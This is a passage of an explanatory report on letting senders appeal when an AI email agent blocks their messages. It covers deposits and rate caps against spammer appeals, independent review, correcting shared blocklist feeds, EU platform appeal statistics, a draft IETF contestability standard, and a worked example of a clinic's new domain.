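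This probably wouldn't work as well now, because an AI can answer such questions without getting tired or annoyed. Questions with checkable answers, such as when the customer asked for the quote and from which address, should work better. A spammer's AI can invent a date, but the user's agent can search the mailbox for the request. When the agent rejects an appeal, it must not say which fact was wrong, or people could use the form to find out whom the user has been writing to.

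Another option is a deposit of, say, $1, which the plumber would get back unless the appeal was dishonest. But this is awkward for someone without a suitable payment card, and if the filter's owner keeps the forfeited deposits, the owner has a reason to find appeals dishonest. It also comes close to the paid delisting that Lewis and Sergeant's standards for blocklists forbid. Atreja and colleagues mention an older proposal that avoids payments by making the sender's computer do a calculation that takes a moderate amount of processing for each message. But spammers can often use other people's infected computers to do the calculations.

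Rate caps seem better, because they cost an honest sender nothing. Suppose a new domain costs $10 and loses the right to appeal after three failures. Each bad appeal then costs a spammer at least $3.33. The bulk emailer e360 earned at most half a cent per message, so no ordinary advertiser could afford this. A scammer could if one reader in 100 lost $1,000, because each reader would then be worth $10 on average. At shared domains such as gmail.com, caps have to apply to each address, or one spammer could use up everyone else's appeals.

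#### Release first, check afterwards

For suspected advertising, the agent could release the message as soon as a verified sender appeals, just as some blocklist operators remove entries on request without asking questions. It would show the message once in the daily digest, then block the sender again if the user dismissed it. Releasing an ad by mistake would take a few seconds of the user's time. The agent shouldn't tell the sender about the dismissal, because that would reveal that the user had read the message.

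If the agent suspects phishing, however, it should keep the message hidden from the user until the sender proves they are who they claim to be, because seeing it once can be enough to cause harm.

### Who decides, and how fast?

An appeal does little good if the filter that blocked the message also reviews it. Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals*, a standard for evaluating technology companies, asks whether at least one person who had no part in the original decision reviews each appeal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for a structurally separate reviewer with guaranteed access to the record, defined timelines, and an outside body to which appeals can be escalated.

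The main objection is that two independent reviewers may disagree indefinitely. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from an association of trust and safety professionals, explains that appeals usually go through much the same process as the original review. If the two reviews differ too much, one keeps restoring what the other keeps removing. The way to address this risk is to make the first filter follow the appeal reviewer's decision, for example by recording an exception for the plumber.

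To keep costs down, a different model could decide appeals first and pass close cases to the user, who is the authority on their own rules. Staff at the agent's maker would investigate only when several appeals pointed to a shared fault.

The deadline for answering an appeal should depend on when the message stops being useful. The sender, such as a plumber, could enter that date on the appeal form. An automated review can answer within an hour whatever the date, so claiming to be in a hurry wouldn't make it faster. The date matters only when the agent has to ask the user, and the agent can ask before that date.

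#### Correcting the copies

If the agent blocked a message because of a shared feed, releasing that message leaves the sender blocked by everyone else who uses that feed. The feed's operator should therefore record who copied each entry and send them the correction.

A spammer might then win one easy appeal and use it to clear a bad reputation everywhere. To prevent this, the agent should pass on corrected facts but not the user's preferences. For example, it should report that the domain belongs to the plumber, which is true for every customer, but not that this customer wanted the quote. The agent should include the evidence so that the feed's operator can check the correction before passing it on.

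### What happened when people appealed against platforms

The best evidence on appeals comes from social media in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) covers appeals to the platforms themselves and to outside dispute bodies. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these outside bodies, gives its results in its *Transparency Report* (2026). *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares several of the bodies, including User Rights in Berlin, where Eder and Russo work.

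| Who decided | Period | Cases | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms (European Commission) | First two years | 165 million appeals | 30% |
| Platforms (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million complaints | 39.1% |
| Dispute bodies (European Commission) | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 disputes | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, removed posts it could review | April 2025 to March 2026 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
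| Appeals Centre Europe, suspended accounts it could review | April 2025 to March 2026 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| User Rights (Eder and colleagues) | 2025 | All concluded proceedings | 84.4% |

The 84.4% is a misleading measure of how often platforms are wrong. When User Rights needed to see the restricted content, 66% of its decisions were based on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user. Platforms also failed to send content to Appeals Centre Europe, which made more than 7,000 default decisions as a result. Counting those as reversals would bring its overall reversal rate to 88%. Its 52% reversal rate for removed posts it actually reviewed is a better guide to how often platforms are wrong.

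None of these figures is an error rate, because people choose which decisions to appeal. In Maynard's figures, the rates range from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

The 52% reversal rate is a poor guide for email agents. A platform's rules are public and its users have accounts they can lose, while an agent's rules are private and a spammer can come back with a new domain. Reversals could be much rarer if most appeals come from spammers, or more common if agents are poor at guessing what their users want.

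The practical problems of platform appeals apply more closely to agents. A reviewer needs the message and the reasons for the block, so the agent has to keep both. A successful appeal also has to have some effect. Platforms don't have to follow the dispute bodies' decisions, and in User Rights' cases the outcome matched its recommendation nearly 90% of the time at TikTok but about 13% at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which would be much too slow for a plumbing quote.

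#### Do appeals make people feel fairly treated?

Letting blocked senders appeal may not make them see the filtering as fairer. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that tested several designs for appealing moderation decisions. Compared with having no appeal at all, none of the designs made participants see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Participants often objected to automated moderation itself, which an individual appeal can't change.

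Atreja and colleagues point out, though, that the cases were hypothetical and that participants lost their appeals no matter what they wrote. So the experiment shows that an appeal with no chance of success doesn't make people feel better, but not how a plumber would feel after an appeal got the quote delivered. It still suggests that a company shouldn't offer appeals mainly to make senders feel heard.

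### Draft standards for challenging agents

No adopted standard lets a blocked sender challenge an AI agent's decision. The closest proposal seems to be *Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026), a draft that an independent researcher submitted to the IETF in August. The IETF hasn't adopted it. Under this scheme, the permission for an agent's action comes with a signed record of where people can contest the action, who may do so, by when, who chose the forum, and whether filing an appeal pauses the action.

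Pinto designed it for people like Alice, whose account an agent suspends although she had no part in authorising the agent. Several of the rules would suit blocked senders:

- Issuing a notice doesn't count as delivering it, and the deadline can't run from a time that only the issuer vouches for.
- If an action disables someone's login, there must be a way to appeal without that login.
- Rate limits and deposits must not silently change who may appeal or how long they have.
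- A notice must let the recipient check that it's genuine, because a fake one could lead people to a scammer's website.

The draft doesn't decide disputes or judge whether a forum is fair. If the agent's maker picks the forum alone, the record shows only that the choice was unilateral. The draft also assumes a specific authorised action. Suspending an account is clearly such an action, but a maker could argue that leaving a quote out of a summary isn't.

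Two other drafts posted with the IETF, the *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025) and *ADRP*, cover disputes that arise from dealings between agents, such as broken service agreements. They would be a poor fit for the plumber, who has no agreement with the customer's agent.

### A worked dispute: the clinic's new domain

Suppose a clinic has just changed its domain from harbourclinic.example to harbourstreet.example. On Monday it emails a patient that a scan appointment is available for Thursday, and asks her to confirm by noon on Wednesday. The email links to a page that asks for her date of birth.

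The patient's agent suspects phishing because the email's domain is 12 days old, the patient knows the clinic under another domain, and a shared feed has labelled the new one "possible impersonation". The agent puts the chance of phishing at 90%, above the 83% threshold from the earlier example, so it hides the email. Some agents would instead show possible medical mail with a warning. The patient has turned on notices for verified senders who claim to be from a medical service.

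| Time | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | The clinic's email passes the DMARC check and reaches the inbox | Patient must confirm by Wednesday noon |
| 9:01 | The agent hides the email and saves its evidence | It keeps both for 90 days |
| 9:02 | The agent's maker sends the clinic a notice with a case number and the ground "unconfirmed identity" | Clinic has 30 days from delivery to appeal |
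| 10:40 | The receptionist finds the form on the maker's website, enters the case number and old domain, and gives Wednesday noon as the deadline | Maker must answer within one hour of receiving proof |
| 10:45 | The clinic sends the case number from its old domain, with a valid DKIM signature | |
| 10:46 | A second model finds three years of correspondence with the old domain and releases the email | |
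| 10:48 | The maker tells the clinic that it has confirmed its identity, and sends the evidence to the feed | Feed must check and pass on the correction within 24 hours |
| 15:00 | The feed removes its label and alerts everyone who copied it, and their agents release emails to 40 other patients | |
| 18:30 | The patient reads the email and books the scan | |

The notice contains no link, because a busy receptionist might take it for phishing or, worse, get used to clicking links like it. It repeats nothing from the email, because the email is about someone's health. The 10:48 reply confirms the clinic's identity but doesn't disclose whether the patient has seen the message.

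Suppose a scammer sends the same email from a lookalike domain. The domain can pass DMARC, so the scammer gets the same notice and can file the same appeal. But the scammer can't send the case number from the clinic's old domain, so the email stays hidden, and the scammer learns only that the agent didn't believe the claimed identity. If the scammer had broken into the old domain, the appeal would succeed, but they could have written to the patient from there anyway.

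A real clinic might also have lost control of its old domain. The second model would then pass the case to the patient by 10:40 on Tuesday with the question "A sender says that your clinic has a new email address. Do you want to check with the clinic?" and an instruction to use a phone number she already has. If she didn't respond by Wednesday noon, the clinic would be told only that the maker couldn't confirm its identity, which keeps her lack of response private.

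The process works worst if the clinic has a broken SPF record and no DKIM signature. The agent can't safely reply, so nobody at the clinic learns about the block on Monday. By Wednesday noon the patient hasn't confirmed, and unless the receptionist phones her, the clinic will probably give the appointment to someone else.
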